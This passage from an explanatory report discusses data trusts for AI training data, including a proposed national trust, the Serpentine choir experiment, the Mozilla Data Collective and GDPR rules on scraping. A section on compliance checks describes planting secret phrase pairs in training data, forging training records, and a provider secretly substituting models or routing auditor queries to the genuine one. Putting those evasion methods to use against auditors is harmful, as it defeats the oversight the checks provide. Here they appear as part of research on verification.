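The consent manager's fiduciary duty is also less valuable than it sounds, because a duty of loyalty matters most when the person who owes it has choices to make, and a consent manager makes few. It does design the screen on which people consent, and a loyal manager would not make "accept" prominent and "refuse" hard to find. That is useful, but a consumer protection rule could achieve much the same.

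European law allows more group bargaining through data cooperatives. Under the Data Governance Act, a cooperative can try to influence the terms that data users offer and look for compromises when data concerns several members who disagree, as with the sisters and their family's genome. But under the Act, GDPR rights are personal and nobody can waive them, so if a cooperative with 60,000 members negotiates a good agreement with a supermarket, each member still has to decide whether to consent to it.

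The Londoners at the Greenwich workshop said they would rather leave such decisions to trained people chosen by the public. Under both laws, they would get better information and an easier way to say no, but they would still have to answer the requests themselves.

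## The proposal for a national public trust over AI training data

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a single public body that would collect the data commercial AI developers most need, decide for a whole country who may use it, and charge those developers a share of their revenue. Under EU and Indian law, by contrast, an intermediary must refer each decision to the person the data is about.

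The paper dates from the months after ChatGPT's release, when developers were training models on enormous amounts of text copied from the internet. Chan and colleagues call this material the *digital commons*, meaning humanity's intellectual and cultural work in digital form, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and Reddit discussions. Companies sell access to models trained on it, while other people bear many of the harms. When someone gets an answer from a chatbot instead of visiting the website it came from, the site loses advertising revenue. An illustrator may lose work to a model that learned from her drawings. If people stop contributing as a result, the commons decays.

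A single illustrator who withholds her drawings from a model trained on billions of images has no more bargaining power than Ruth had alone against her supermarket.

### A trust that nobody has to join

Ruth chose her trust from several and could leave it. Under the 2023 proposal, text from the public web would enter the trust when the trust copied it, even if the writer had never heard of the scheme. This would solve the problem of recruiting members, which the British pilots never reached. It would also remove competition between trusts as a check on bad trustees, because there would be only one trust for this purpose.

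The public would be the beneficiary. Chan and colleagues want a board that represents a wide range of society and reports regularly to the legislature, but leave the rest of its governance for later. They do not say who would appoint the trustees or whether a citizen could sue them.

A data trust has been defined as a legal vehicle, but the proposed national trust would be hard to set up as a private trust because "the public" is not an identifiable class of beneficiaries. A charitable trust might work for some of its purposes. A legislature would more likely create a public body by statute and write the board's duties into the law, so "trust" would describe the board's role rather than the body's legal form.

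The trust would hold three kinds of data:

- **Web data.** The trust would copy the internet continually, within copyright and privacy law, and could start from existing collections such as Common Crawl. Experts would document the data and look for errors, personal information and deliberate sabotage. Where a site forbids copying, the trust would work with it to let users opt in.
- **User data.** This includes the emails, searches and posts that companies like Google and Meta hold. People could transfer it voluntarily, or the government could order the companies to hand it over.
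- **Human ratings.** Developers pay people to compare a model's answers and then train the model to give answers that people prefer. These workers could put their ratings into the trust to strengthen their own bargaining position.

Only commercial developers of large, general-purpose models would need a licence, and the trust would not pursue small teams or academic researchers. A company could exploit this by paying a non-profit to train a model for it on other data. Chan and colleagues expect the trust to catch the company when it starts selling the model.

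The developers would receive copies of the data. Mayo's start-ups train their models inside an enclave, but Chan and colleagues think that training a large model would be infeasible if developers could access the data only through the trust's own systems. If a developer leaked its copy, the trust could only punish the developer afterwards.

### What a royalty would raise

A licence could require outside audits of a model, or limits on how fast customers can generate text with it. Its main term would be a royalty on the model's revenue. The money would go into funds to support the people who sustain the commons, for example through grants for artists, and later perhaps workers displaced by AI. Canada has done something similar on a small scale, with a levy on blank cassettes and CDs that goes to Canadian artists.

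Chan and colleagues set no rate. To get a sense of the sums, assume that Anthropic's revenue is $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year. An assumed royalty of 5% would bring in $3.4 billion a year, or $10 for each of about 340 million US residents. The result changes in proportion to the rate:

| Assumed royalty | Total per year | Per US resident |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.68 billion | $2 |
| 5% | $3.4 billion | $10 |
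| 10% | $6.8 billion | $20 |
| 30% | $20.4 billion | $60 |

The proposal is for targeted funds, and $3.4 billion would pay for 200,000 grants of $17,000 each. Split equally among all residents, the same money would come to $10 each, which would not compensate anyone for losing a job. Paying every resident $1,000 a year would take $340 billion, five times Anthropic's assumed annual revenue. Other developers would pay too, and the income would grow as AI took over more paid work. Chan and colleagues prefer this approach to a windfall tax, which would raise nothing until some company made extraordinary profits.

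A developer would owe a royalty on revenue even if it were losing money. At 5%, a developer with quarterly revenue of $17 billion would owe $850 million. Developers would probably pass some of the cost on to their customers.

The calculation also depends on the whole royalty going to Americans. Anthropic has customers in many countries, and people all over the world wrote the text its models are trained on. A national trust has no obvious way to pay contributors abroad, such as a Wikipedia editor in Kenya.

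### Planting secret phrases

The trust's bargaining power depends on developers using only its data. Chan and colleagues assume that a developer has agreed to this in a contract, and propose three ways to check whether it complies.

The trust would first hide secret pairs of phrases, or *digital signatures*, in the data. For example, it might always follow "the brass heron of Wick" with "eleven violet spoons". The developer trains its model without knowing about the pair. The trust then enters the first phrase, and if the model continues with the second, it has almost certainly learned from the trust's copy.

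This would prove that the trust's data went into the model, but a developer could also train on a private collection and still pass. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the model's performance with what researchers would predict from the amount of data the developer had requested. This comparison would probably catch only large discrepancies.

A good signature must be hard for the developer to find, be learned from a single reading, almost never turn up in other models, and leave the model's performance intact. In 2023 it was unclear whether any method could do all this. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The researchers used a computer to tune the planted passages so that they pushed the parameters in the same direction as the secret pair would have, without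 containing the pair itself. Planted text made up less than 0.005% of the training data, and performance on standard tests did not noticeably suffer. In the largest model, the probability of getting such a strong match by chance was about 1 in 10<sup>55</sup>.

However, the planted passages were mostly gibberish, and an ordinary quality filter marked all of them as low quality. Developers routinely filter their training text, so an honest licensee could delete the signatures by accident and then fail the test. The experiment also trained the models on the planted passages repeatedly, so it did not show that training on them once is enough.

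*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes a way to detect whether a model was trained on a document. The method produces several readable rewrites of the document, each with its own hidden statistical pattern, and releases only one. If a model consistently assigns the released version a higher probability than the private ones, the model was probably trained on it. This worked for four test sets that appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of it.

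The trust would need to see the probabilities that the model assigns to each version, which it could demand in the licence. It would also have to hand out reworded copies of other people's writing. A small sample would be enough, but some writers would still object. One benefit is that the trust could give each developer a different version and trace a leaked copy to the developer who leaked it.

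### Replaying parts of the training

To find out whether anything else went into a model, Chan and colleagues rely on *proof of learning*, a method published in 2021. A model starts as a set of random numbers. The developer's computers process a batch of text, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat this many times. Under this method, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, and records which texts it used between checkpoints.

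The trust would test whether the starting numbers were random, since the developer might have begun with a model it had already trained in secret. It would then choose some of the checkpoints, repeat the recorded training from each, and check whether the result matched the next checkpoint. Computers do not repeat these calculations exactly, so the trust would have to tolerate small differences.

Replaying every step would be the most convincing check, but it would amount to training the model again. Suppose the trust replays a random 1% of the steps and recognises every false step it replays. If a developer has falsified 100 steps, the trust has a 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, chance of missing them all. With 500 false steps, the chance is less than 1%. A secret dataset large enough to improve a model would usually affect many steps, so the trust would probably detect it. The older rule,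 which Chan and colleagues mention, was to replay the steps that changed the model most. A developer that knew this rule could try to keep its secret changes small. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which concerns companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model, examines how sealed rankings of this kind affect the cost of an audit.

A dishonest developer could also forge its records by replacing a batch of forbidden text with an innocent batch that changes the model in nearly the same way. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) tested the known methods in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. The forgeries left errors often several orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary differences between computer runs, so a verifier who sets a tight tolerance would catch them. Suliman and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that a perfect forgery may be computationally infeasible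 even for simple models. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) describes another method, in which the forger invents the checkpoints first and then looks for data to fit them.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most practical system so far. Its software runs alongside the training. At each step, it records a fingerprint of the data and of the model before and after, and adds a signed entry to a chain that nobody can later edit undetected. Replaying about 1% of the steps detected added, removed or swapped data almost every time, provided there was enough of it to affect the model meaningfully. An earlier statistical method, which relies on the tendency of models to briefly memorize the data they were just trained on, often missed added data, the kind of cheating that would matter most to the trust.

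The system made training at most 19% slower in the largest test, which used a model with about 2 billion parameters, still small compared with leading commercial models. The system also relies on the developer being unable to tamper with the program that signs the entries, which runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. A well-funded company with billions of dollars at stake would have the resources and a strong incentive to try to tamper with the program.

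Developers would also hesitate to share their checkpoints, because a checkpoint is a complete copy of the model. Chan and colleagues suggest that the trust could check them confidentially or use a third party legally bound to secrecy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes another option, which is to run the checks on a neutral group of computers that both sides agree to trust.

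In principle, a cryptographic technique called a *zero-knowledge proof* could remove the need for trust. It lets a developer prove a statement about its training without revealing anything else. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because it runs for a long time and each step depends on the previous one. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), proving training takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. One earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a modest image-recognition model.

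Liang and colleagues therefore prove how well a finished model performs on texts that an auditor chooses, which is easier. The main calculations took under a minute to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trust could use such a proof to confirm that a model performs as well as its developer says, but not to find out what the developer trained it on.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) found that most of the certification protocols it examined either trusted the developer's data or model, or did not clearly specify when the developer sees the audit questions. A developer who sees the questions early enough can prepare data or a model to pass the audit. The trust would have to make developers submit a fingerprint of the finished model before showing them any of its tests.

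### Checking the model that customers use

A developer could pass both of these checks, continue training the model on its own data, and sell that version instead. Chan and colleagues suggest that the company renting computers to the developer receive a fingerprint of the approved model and refuse to run any other. This does not work if the developer owns its computers, but the trust could then send secret, unusual questions to both the approved model and the public service, and compare the probabilities each assigns to possible answers. Chan and colleagues concede that the trust can do little if nobody outside the developer has the approved model.

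Later research on detecting whether a service has secretly substituted a cheaper model also applies here. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish models from compressed versions of themselves by their text alone, but their classifiers did no better than chance. Comparing the models' output probabilities works better, but not every company reveals them. A provider can also learn to recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues think hardware that certifies which model is running could solve the problem, if providers adopt it.

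The opposite mistake is to accuse an honest company. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six existing methods on Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations. Each method wrongly flagged the provider in at least one configuration, and three did so every time the model's step-by-step reasoning was switched off. Such changes can alter a model's behaviour more than compressing the model or removing its tendency to refuse requests.

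Lu and colleagues list the permitted configurations in advance and test whether any single one explains all the evidence. Their method kept false accusations within the chosen limit in every setting they tried, and it detected substitutes far better than the older methods. A trust could easily put such a list into its licence, but it would need access to the approved model to learn how that model behaves in each configuration. For closed models, Lu and colleagues used the developer's own service as the reference, which is the service the trust would be trying to check.

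The trust would have to repeat much of this whenever a developer updated its model. Chan and colleagues recognised that chatbots keep learning from users' feedback, and wanted each new set of feedback to go through the same checks.

### Why a developer would sign

All three checks apply only to developers that have agreed to them. Chan and colleagues think a ban on copying the internet would be infeasible and harm researchers and archivists, so developers could still collect data themselves.

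The strongest incentive would be a law requiring the trust's authorisation before anyone trains a commercial model on data from the internet. The trust could investigate any new model that lacked authorisation and sue its developer. This would probably work, at least for large domestic companies, but a legislature would have to be willing to pass the law. Developers could also avoid a national law if they were able to train their models abroad.

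A milder option is a certificate, like the Fair Trade label on coffee, for developers that use only the trust's data. It would work only if customers noticed the label, cared about it, and spent enough to cover the cost of complying. Chan and colleagues admit they don't know whether the last condition holds. That seems doubtful, because a business choosing a model to write its software will probably care much more about how well the model works than about the label.

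The trust could also offer a better product. Few developers enjoy cleaning and documenting data, and some would pay experts to do it. They might also bear less of the blame for harm traced to the data. Most web pages carry no licence, so by default their authors keep all rights. Chan and colleagues suggest empowering the trust to license such pages to developers. This is probably the best of the voluntary incentives, since no developer could get permission from millions of authors individually. But the trust would be selling those authors' rights, so Parliament or Congress would have to give it that power, perhaps against the authors' wishes. How much developers would pay depends on whether they need a licence, which courts are still deciding.

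### Taking user data by law

Chan and colleagues expect few people to transfer their own emails and posts voluntarily, even if the service prompted them each time they opened it. The government could instead order companies to hand over their users' data. Chan and colleagues accept that this "may appear radical", but argue that companies already hold the data under terms that hardly anyone reads, and that private control without accountability is much worse than public control.

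A trustee can owe a fiduciary duty to someone who never agreed to the trust. The boy in the first example didn't choose his aunt as trustee, but she still had to be loyal to him. Not every compulsory trustee works for the person whose property they hold, however. When someone in England goes bankrupt, most of their property passes to a trustee, even if they object, and the trustee manages it for their creditors. Under the 2023 proposal, people whose emails went into the trust could similarly find them managed more for other people's benefit than for their own.

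Chan and colleagues describe trustees as people who act only in the interests of those whose asset they manage, but the trust is supposed to manage its data on behalf of the public. The difference matters little for an encyclopaedia article, but it would matter if a developer offered an extra $1 billion a year for the nation's private emails. The money would pay for many artists' grants, and the public as a whole might be better off. But language models sometimes memorise and repeat their training text, so a woman who had written to her sister about a miscarriage would risk having her words exposed in return for, at most, a few dollars' worth of public benefit. A trustee loyal to her would refuse the offer or at least ask her first, while one loyal to the public could accept it.

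The trustee would have a financial interest of its own if royalties paid for the trust's staff and computers, as Chan and colleagues suggest they might. The developer would need its own copy of the emails because the proposal does not rely on an enclave.

A right to refuse would make it much easier to justify treating the trust as a fiduciary. Other people whose writing appears in the data, such as email correspondents, would need the same right. Chan and colleagues want the trust to help people who change their minds get their data erased, but they do not say whether anyone could refuse a compulsory transfer. If people could leave easily and the trust asked them before any sensitive use, the scheme would resemble the default trusts that Delacroix and Lawrence considered, and a duty of loyalty to each person would make sense. Otherwise the trust would be a public authority that takes private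 data for public purposes. Legislatures sometimes allow this for a census or a disease register, but they do so without treating the agency as a fiduciary for each person or household.

The compulsory version would probably conflict with European law. A statute can give a public body a legal basis for processing personal data without consent, but the GDPR requires such a statute to be proportionate to its aim. Copying everyone's emails so that companies can train chatbots would be hard to justify as proportionate.

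### Capture and cost

Chan and colleagues worry that AI companies would lobby the government, corrupt board members or buy off individual data holders. They propose disclosure of the trust's funding, strict conflict-of-interest rules and regular reviews by independent organisations. These measures are sensible, but they do not address the trust's dependence on its customers. A handful of developers would pay nearly all the royalties, and if the trust lost one of them, it might have to cancel grants that artists were counting on. Mayo has a similar incentive to approve projects, but it was not created to stand up to the companies it deals with.

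The government might also pressure the trust. It could demand data to train a model for its intelligence services despite the trustees' privacy concerns, or have politically awkward facts removed from the training data. A single collection would make such censorship more effective, because every commercial model in the country would learn from the same edited text. Adding the nation's emails would make the trust even more tempting to an intelligence service.

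Chan and colleagues want the trust to be as independent as a central bank. But a central bank usually has a fairly narrow job, such as keeping inflation low, and outsiders can see whether it is succeeding. The trust would have no comparable target because it would have to weigh artists' incomes against privacy and the progress of AI, so outsiders would find it harder to tell whether its board was being independent or just doing a bad job. Letting the trust keep part of its royalties would free it from the government's budget but make it more dependent on developers.

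Copying and cleaning the internet, hiring good engineers and checking every large model would be expensive. Replaying part of each training run may be more affordable. If a run cost $1 billion, repeating 1% of it would cost roughly $10 million, which is small next to a royalty of $3.4 billion. But the trust would have to pay for its data and staff before it received any royalties, so it would need public money to start.

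That would require considerable political will. In 2023 Chan and colleagues thought that will might already exist, because ChatGPT had caught the public's attention, several governments were drafting rules for AI, and Getty Images was suing an AI company for using its photographs.

### What governments have done since

No government appears to have created a trust like this one, but several countries have considered or adopted something that resembles part of it.

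India has come closest on royalties. In December 2025, a government committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on copyrighted works in return for royalties, which a central body would collect and distribute. The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

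The Delhi High Court has taken a different view from the committee in a case against OpenAI. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the court held that developing large language models would become uneconomic if training required licences from many sources. This is an argument against making developers negotiate with every publisher, but it has less force against a single national licence at a reasonable price.

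India's technology ministry also launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training at the end of October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) explains that the framework proposes secure environments and privacy safeguards. This sounds more like Mayo's enclave than a national collection that developers can copy.

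Britain is building a National Data Library, which the government announced in January 2025. The OECD describes it as a way to share valuable public-sector data with businesses, researchers and public servants, partly to support AI. It is a national public body for data, like the one Chan and colleagues proposed, but it draws on the government's own records rather than on the web or people's emails.

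In Australia, the advocacy group Good Ancestors has proposed a permit for AI training and a fund for creators. Its chief executive argues in *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (The Strategist, 2026) that AI companies are considering training their most advanced models in Australia but may choose other countries if the copyright question isn't settled soon. Any country that introduced a royalty on its own would face the same threat and would probably have to keep the rate low.

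## Voluntary collections licensed for AI training

A national trust would need a legislature to make developers pay for data they can already copy. Two smaller schemes need no new law, because people agreed to supply the material and most of it is not on the open web. They are an experiment with 15 British choirs and the Mozilla Data Collective, an online marketplace for datasets.

### Fifteen choirs and a songbook

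The Berlin-based artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst had already trained an AI model on Herndon's voice. For *The Call*, an exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London in autumn 2024, they wanted a model that could sing like a choir. The Art Newspaper (2024) reported beforehand that the project would also test a proposal for cultural organisations to experiment with data trusts.

The artists wrote a songbook and travelled around Britain to record community choirs singing from it. Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2024) explain in *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* that both the music and the recording method were chosen to suit AI training. Eight soloists, each with a microphone, stood in a circle with the rest of the choir around them. Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset* lists 483 recordings.

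IRCAM, a French music research institute, and engineers at Stability AI worked with the artists on the models. IRCAM's model was trained only on the better takes. The plan was to exhibit its artificial choral voice alongside some of the original recordings and to use it to produce new choral music.

### The singers' rights and who managed them

In Britain, recording a live performance or copying the recording generally requires the performer's consent. This applies to each member of a choir, so the singers could withhold their consent before the recording began. The soloists also had data protection rights, because a recognisable voice is personal data.

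Serpentine set up what it called a Trusted Data Intermediary to manage these rights, a team of the gallery's curators, legal experts and an "independent data steward", Jennifer Ding, who was the choirs' main contact. Ding was independent of the AI developers, but she was hardly independent of the project, since she led the experiment with a colleague from Serpentine. The company that signed the contracts is called Serpentine LLC by Ding and colleagues, but SG Commerce Limited on the dataset card.

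The lawyers drafted two agreements. The first, between the singers and the company, covered who could use the recordings and for what, as well as security, credit and payment. The second let soloists authorise the company to exercise their data rights for them, much as Ruth authorised her trustee.

The choral data arrangement was probably not a legal trust. Ding and colleagues describe a company, a contract and an authorisation, but don't mention anyone declaring that the company held the singers' rights for their benefit. The project's own report, *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025), puts "Trust" in quotation marks. When the artists recorded more singers at a festival in June 2025, SXSW London's *Holly Herndon Ai Choral Dataset Recording* promised visitors a rights agreement "to ensure you keep your rights". That sounds like a licence, under which the singers permit certain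 uses without transferring their rights.

A legal trust would have been easier to create here than in Ruth's case. British performers can assign their right to authorise copies of a recording, so the singers could have transferred that right to a trustee without anyone having to settle whether GDPR rights are assignable.

The choice affects what a singer can do if she is unhappy with the company's decisions. The company is probably the soloists' agent when it exercises their data rights, so it may owe them a duty of loyalty in that role. The other singers seem to have only a contract. If the company licensed the recordings cheaply to one of the gallery's sponsors, those singers would have to show that it had broken a term of that contract.

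### Thirty-seven voters

Ding began with video calls in which any singer could ask how the training worked. A survey followed and received more than 100 responses from across the 15 choirs. Its introduction stated that the recordings "will be used to train an AI model", so the artists' own use of them was already settled, but the singers could influence what happened afterwards.

Of the singers who answered, 4% were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model on their singing, but more than 25% were uncomfortable with other people doing so. A single yes-or-no question about AI training would not have shown this difference. More of them cared about credit for their choir (92%) than for themselves (34%). Many disliked the word "data" for what they had done, and some called it "dehumanising".

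The team then put 20 statements about possible users and uses to a vote on Polis, an online tool that groups voters with similar opinions. Two of the three resulting groups were wary of commercial use and public sharing, and the third was more relaxed. But 90% of all voters agreed to share the recordings with people who kept to the licence, and about 80% were interested in non-commercial sharing if users credited the choirs and passed on their own work under the same terms.

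Only 37 of the hundreds of singers voted, so 80% means about 30 people. The singers had met the artists, sung for the project and been personally invited to take part, which is about as much encouragement as any data trust could give its members. The low turnout fits what the Greenwich workshop suggested, that most people would rather leave such decisions to somebody competent.

Ding and colleagues think the intermediary did well at turning the singers' preferences into legal terms, but they leave open how this could work for datasets with many more contributors. *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, a page by Future Art Ecosystems, the Serpentine programme behind the experiment, lists participatory decision-making and legal constraints as the main challenges and hiring a data steward as one of the best practices. Hiring a steward is sensible, but governing the recordings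 of just 15 choirs with a steward, a team of curators and two law firms requires a lot of people.

### What the choirs' licence allows

The licence that Serpentine (2025) published in January 2025 follows the vote fairly closely. People may train models on the recordings for non-commercial art, education, research or private use. They may not pass the recordings on or extract individual soloists, and they must store the files in Britain or in a country whose data protection Britain considers adequate. If they publish a model, they must let others reuse it on similar non-commercial terms. Anyone with a commercial purpose must ask the company, which "may either grant or withhold" permission. The licence does not require the company to consult the choirs first.

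A user who breaks any term loses the licence automatically and must delete every copy of the recordings. The licence does not expressly require her to delete a model she has trained. If she has published the model, recipients hold it under a Creative Commons licence, which nobody can revoke as long as the recipients follow its terms.

In a bigger concession, the last section of the licence does not restrict any use "that could lawfully be made without permission". If courts or legislators decided that AI training needs no permission from performers, much of the licence would lose its force. Serpentine could have made users promise to follow the rules regardless. The published text also requires users to obey a code of conduct, but has the placeholder "[URL]" where the code's address should be.

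Serpentine Arts Technologies lists only a compressed preview of the recordings as available, and the preview had 21 downloads in a month. It is unclear whether any company has asked for a commercial licence, or whether Serpentine would refuse one.

### A marketplace for datasets

The Mozilla Data Collective grew out of Common Voice, a project in which volunteers record themselves speaking so that software can learn their languages. According to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025), the collective started in November 2025 with more than 30,000 hours of speech from over a million people. It has since become a separate British company, to which the Mozilla Foundation (2026) has committed up to $10 million.

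By May 2026 more than 190 organisations were sharing over 600 datasets in more than 300 languages. The foundation said it had "thousands" of users, including researchers, journalists and technology companies, but gave no exact number. The collection includes oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon, and newspapers in Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland.

Most uploaders are organisations, and some are businesses that sell data. Pangeanic (2026), a Spanish language-technology company, announced that it had joined the marketplace along with several other commercial suppliers. The person whose voice is in the file therefore often does not negotiate the terms. A storyteller in Cameroon has to rely on whoever recorded her, because the marketplace deals with the uploader. The uploader must promise that it obtained all legally required consents and treated contributors fairly.

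Uploaders can give a dataset away, ask for credit, limit its use to education or research, or exclude certain countries or types of organisation. They can also approve each download individually. The founder, EM Lewis-Jong, said that some uploaders want free use of the resulting model instead of money (Cullen, 2026, *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?*).

Paid datasets became available on 30 July 2026. The uploader sets the price and keeps all of it, and the buyer pays the marketplace a further 5%. The company therefore needs $20 million of sales to earn $1 million in fees, so it will probably depend on Mozilla's money for some time. But the 5% fee also gives it only a weak financial reason to push uploaders into selling.

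### When a user breaks the terms

Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) make each licence a contract between uploader and user alone, and the uploader's "sole recourse" is against the user. The marketplace reserves the right to monitor users but has no obligation to do so. If a folklore archive licensed its recordings for research only and a start-up built a commercial product with them, the archive would have to enforce the licence itself.

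The marketplace, Mozilla Data Collective, can suspend or close the start-up's account. Under its terms for downloaders, the start-up must then delete its copies of the recordings, subject to the archive's licence. The terms do not mention deleting a trained model. If the archive blames the marketplace, it normally has to go to private arbitration under Californian law. The terms cap compensation at $100 for an uploader who has paid nothing.

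These terms date from autumn 2025, before the marketplace became a British company, and may have changed since. Lewis-Jong describes a more active approach, with automated checks on requests, takedown procedures and a community that reports misuse, but concedes that these don't eliminate the risk of bad actors. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026) also reports that staff review every organisation and dataset before accepting them. These measures probably prevent much abuse, but an archive that wants to hold the company to them needs a promise in the contract, and the 2025 terms mostly disclaim such promises.

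The marketplace does not appear to owe uploaders a fiduciary duty. Its terms describe it as "solely" a service provider and rule out any agency relationship. A court would consider what the company does as well as what the terms call it, but hosting files and introducing buyers for a fixed fee is ordinary commercial work, like that of the car dealers in *Hopcraft*. Lewis-Jong calls the company "mission-locked", meaning that its governing documents commit it to serving communities. That commitment may well restrain its directors, but it doesn't give the archive, let alone the storyteller, a right to sue for disloyalty.

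By default, an uploader who stores a dataset on the marketplace's servers gives the marketplace an exclusive licence to host it. She can opt out during the upload, but the marketplace may then offer her different commercial terms. Unlike a trustee, who would have to justify an exclusive default as good for the beneficiaries, the marketplace only needs uploaders to accept it.

Lewis-Jong says uploaders want collective bargaining, but under the marketplace's terms each of them licenses separately. Two archives with recordings of the same language could undercut each other. They could instead appoint a trustee to license both collections through the marketplace, and Lewis-Jong has said the marketplace supports data trusts.

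### Rules without a trustee

Open Future, a European think tank, proposes governing AI datasets as a commons, in which a community sets the rules for a shared dataset and no trustee holds rights for the contributors. Wikipedia works roughly this way. Its editors keep the copyright in what they write, license it to everyone on the same terms and settle the rules through debate, while a foundation runs the servers.

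The choirs came fairly close to a commons. They voted on shared rules, and anyone who publishes a model trained on their singing must let others build on it. The main difference is that a company acts as an intermediary between the choirs and the users, and it can refuse commercial requests and end licences. The Mozilla Data Collective is further from a commons because each uploader sets their own rules.

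A commons is cheaper to run than either scheme and makes it easier for small laboratories to get data. It can also continue if a gallery loses interest. But no one is obliged to consider the interests of a singer who loses the vote, and enforcement is harder when many people hold the rights. If a company broke Wikipedia's licence, each editor could sue only over her own contributions, and few would do so.

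For years Mozilla let anyone download the Common Voice recordings and use them for any purpose. According to SiliconANGLE, communities that had contributed enthusiastically began to ask who benefited once large AI companies absorbed open datasets. Some still wanted everything open, while others wanted payment or more control. According to the Mozilla Foundation, people who want the recordings have had to open an account with the marketplace and accept its terms since October 2025. Anyone who downloaded an earlier version can keep using it.

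### What contributors can hold back

Contributors have the most control over material that does not exist yet. If the choirs had refused to sing, nobody could have obtained those recordings by copying from the web. People can also hold back private archives and speech in languages with little presence online. Lewis-Jong told Cullen that material in thousands of languages and accents is "not sitting on the open web waiting to be scraped". Contributors lose most of this control once the material is first released without restrictions.

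But scarce data doesn't always command a good price. The web is full of choral music, so a developer that the choirs refused might make do with other recordings, though few would have a separate track for each soloist. Oral histories in Mada are much harder to replace, but a language with few speakers also has few paying customers. The communities with the strongest control over their data may therefore earn the least from it.

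These collections are also much smaller than what developers take from the web. The choral dataset fills about 240 gigabytes, but it includes a track from each of 13 microphones for every performance, so at the stated sound quality it holds less than 40 hours of singing. Common Voice has 30,000 hours, but OpenAI trained the first version of its speech-recognition model Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web in 2022, and a version released the following year on about 5 million hours.

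The number of datasets in a catalogue is a poor measure of how much data it holds. One entry in the Mozilla Data Collective catalogue is an 86-kilobyte file of 1,990 English sentences with scores for how hard they are to translate. Common Crawl, one of the collections that a national trust could start from, typically gathers more than two billion web pages per crawl.

A small collection can still be important for a narrow task. The Common Voice recordings would come to about 100 hours per language if they were spread evenly over 300 languages. Losing 100 hours would make little difference to a developer of English speech recognition, but 100 hours could be most of the training data available for a language with almost no recordings online.

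## Whether a data trust can govern AI training data

The choirs in the Serpentine experiment could have refused to sing, but most people whose words and pictures train AI models published them long ago. The case for a data trust over training data depends on whether trustees can keep data from a developer who rejects their terms, whether the developer would care, whether trustees can keep any control once the model exists, and whether they can be loyal to members who want different things from AI.

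### Keeping data away from developers

A developer that wants text from the open web rarely asks permission. Its software, called a *scraper*, copies a page, follows the links on it and copies those pages too. Only a website's operator can post a robots.txt file to ask scrapers to stay away, or put the pages behind a login. If Ruth has spent ten years posting on a forum about heart disease, her trustee can do neither, because the trustee does not control the forum's server, and has to rely on Ruth's legal rights.

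Under the GDPR, a developer needs a legal basis for copying posts about identifiable people. Asking for consent is impractical because the developer doesn't know who most of them are. Developers usually rely on *legitimate interests* instead. This basis applies only if the developer has a lawful and specific interest, if it needs the data to pursue that interest, and if the rights and interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. In May 2025 an appeal court in Cologne accepted this basis at a preliminary stage and refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

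The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wants to limit developers' use of scraped personal data. Under its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), much depends on what people could reasonably expect. Users can expect developers to use their posts if they post on an open platform that warns them about scraping, but not if the platform blocks scrapers and promises to keep their data out of AI. The guidelines are still a draft, and the EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026.

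Under the GDPR, Ruth can also object, on grounds relating to her own situation, to processing based on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. A trustee with authority from 60,000 members could in principle send all their objections in a day. But a developer doesn't have to search its files for people it cannot identify, so the trustee would have to supply the members' usernames. The EDPB suggests opt-out lists that people can join before scraping begins, but doesn't make them compulsory. A member who writes about her illness under a pseudonym may not want her trustee to put that name on a list.

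Data trusts have a better argument under the requirement that developers need the data they use. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects developers to show why other ways of getting data would not be suitable, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response*. Submissions about licensing data directly from individuals seem to have influenced this position. If a trust offered 5,000 hours of voice recordings at a fair price, a developer would find it harder to argue that it had to scrape people's voices from video sites. The argument is much weaker for a general chatbot, because no trust could supply anything close to the whole web.

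Regulators have recently won some concessions without data trusts. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten developers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, have made or promised changes after two years of scrutiny by the ICO. The changes include clearer information and better ways for people to use their rights, which would make a trustee's work easier. An eleventh company, xAI, is under formal investigation. But the ICO says that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with the law. It is discussing this with the government, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), and the government could respond by changing the law rather than making developers change their practices.

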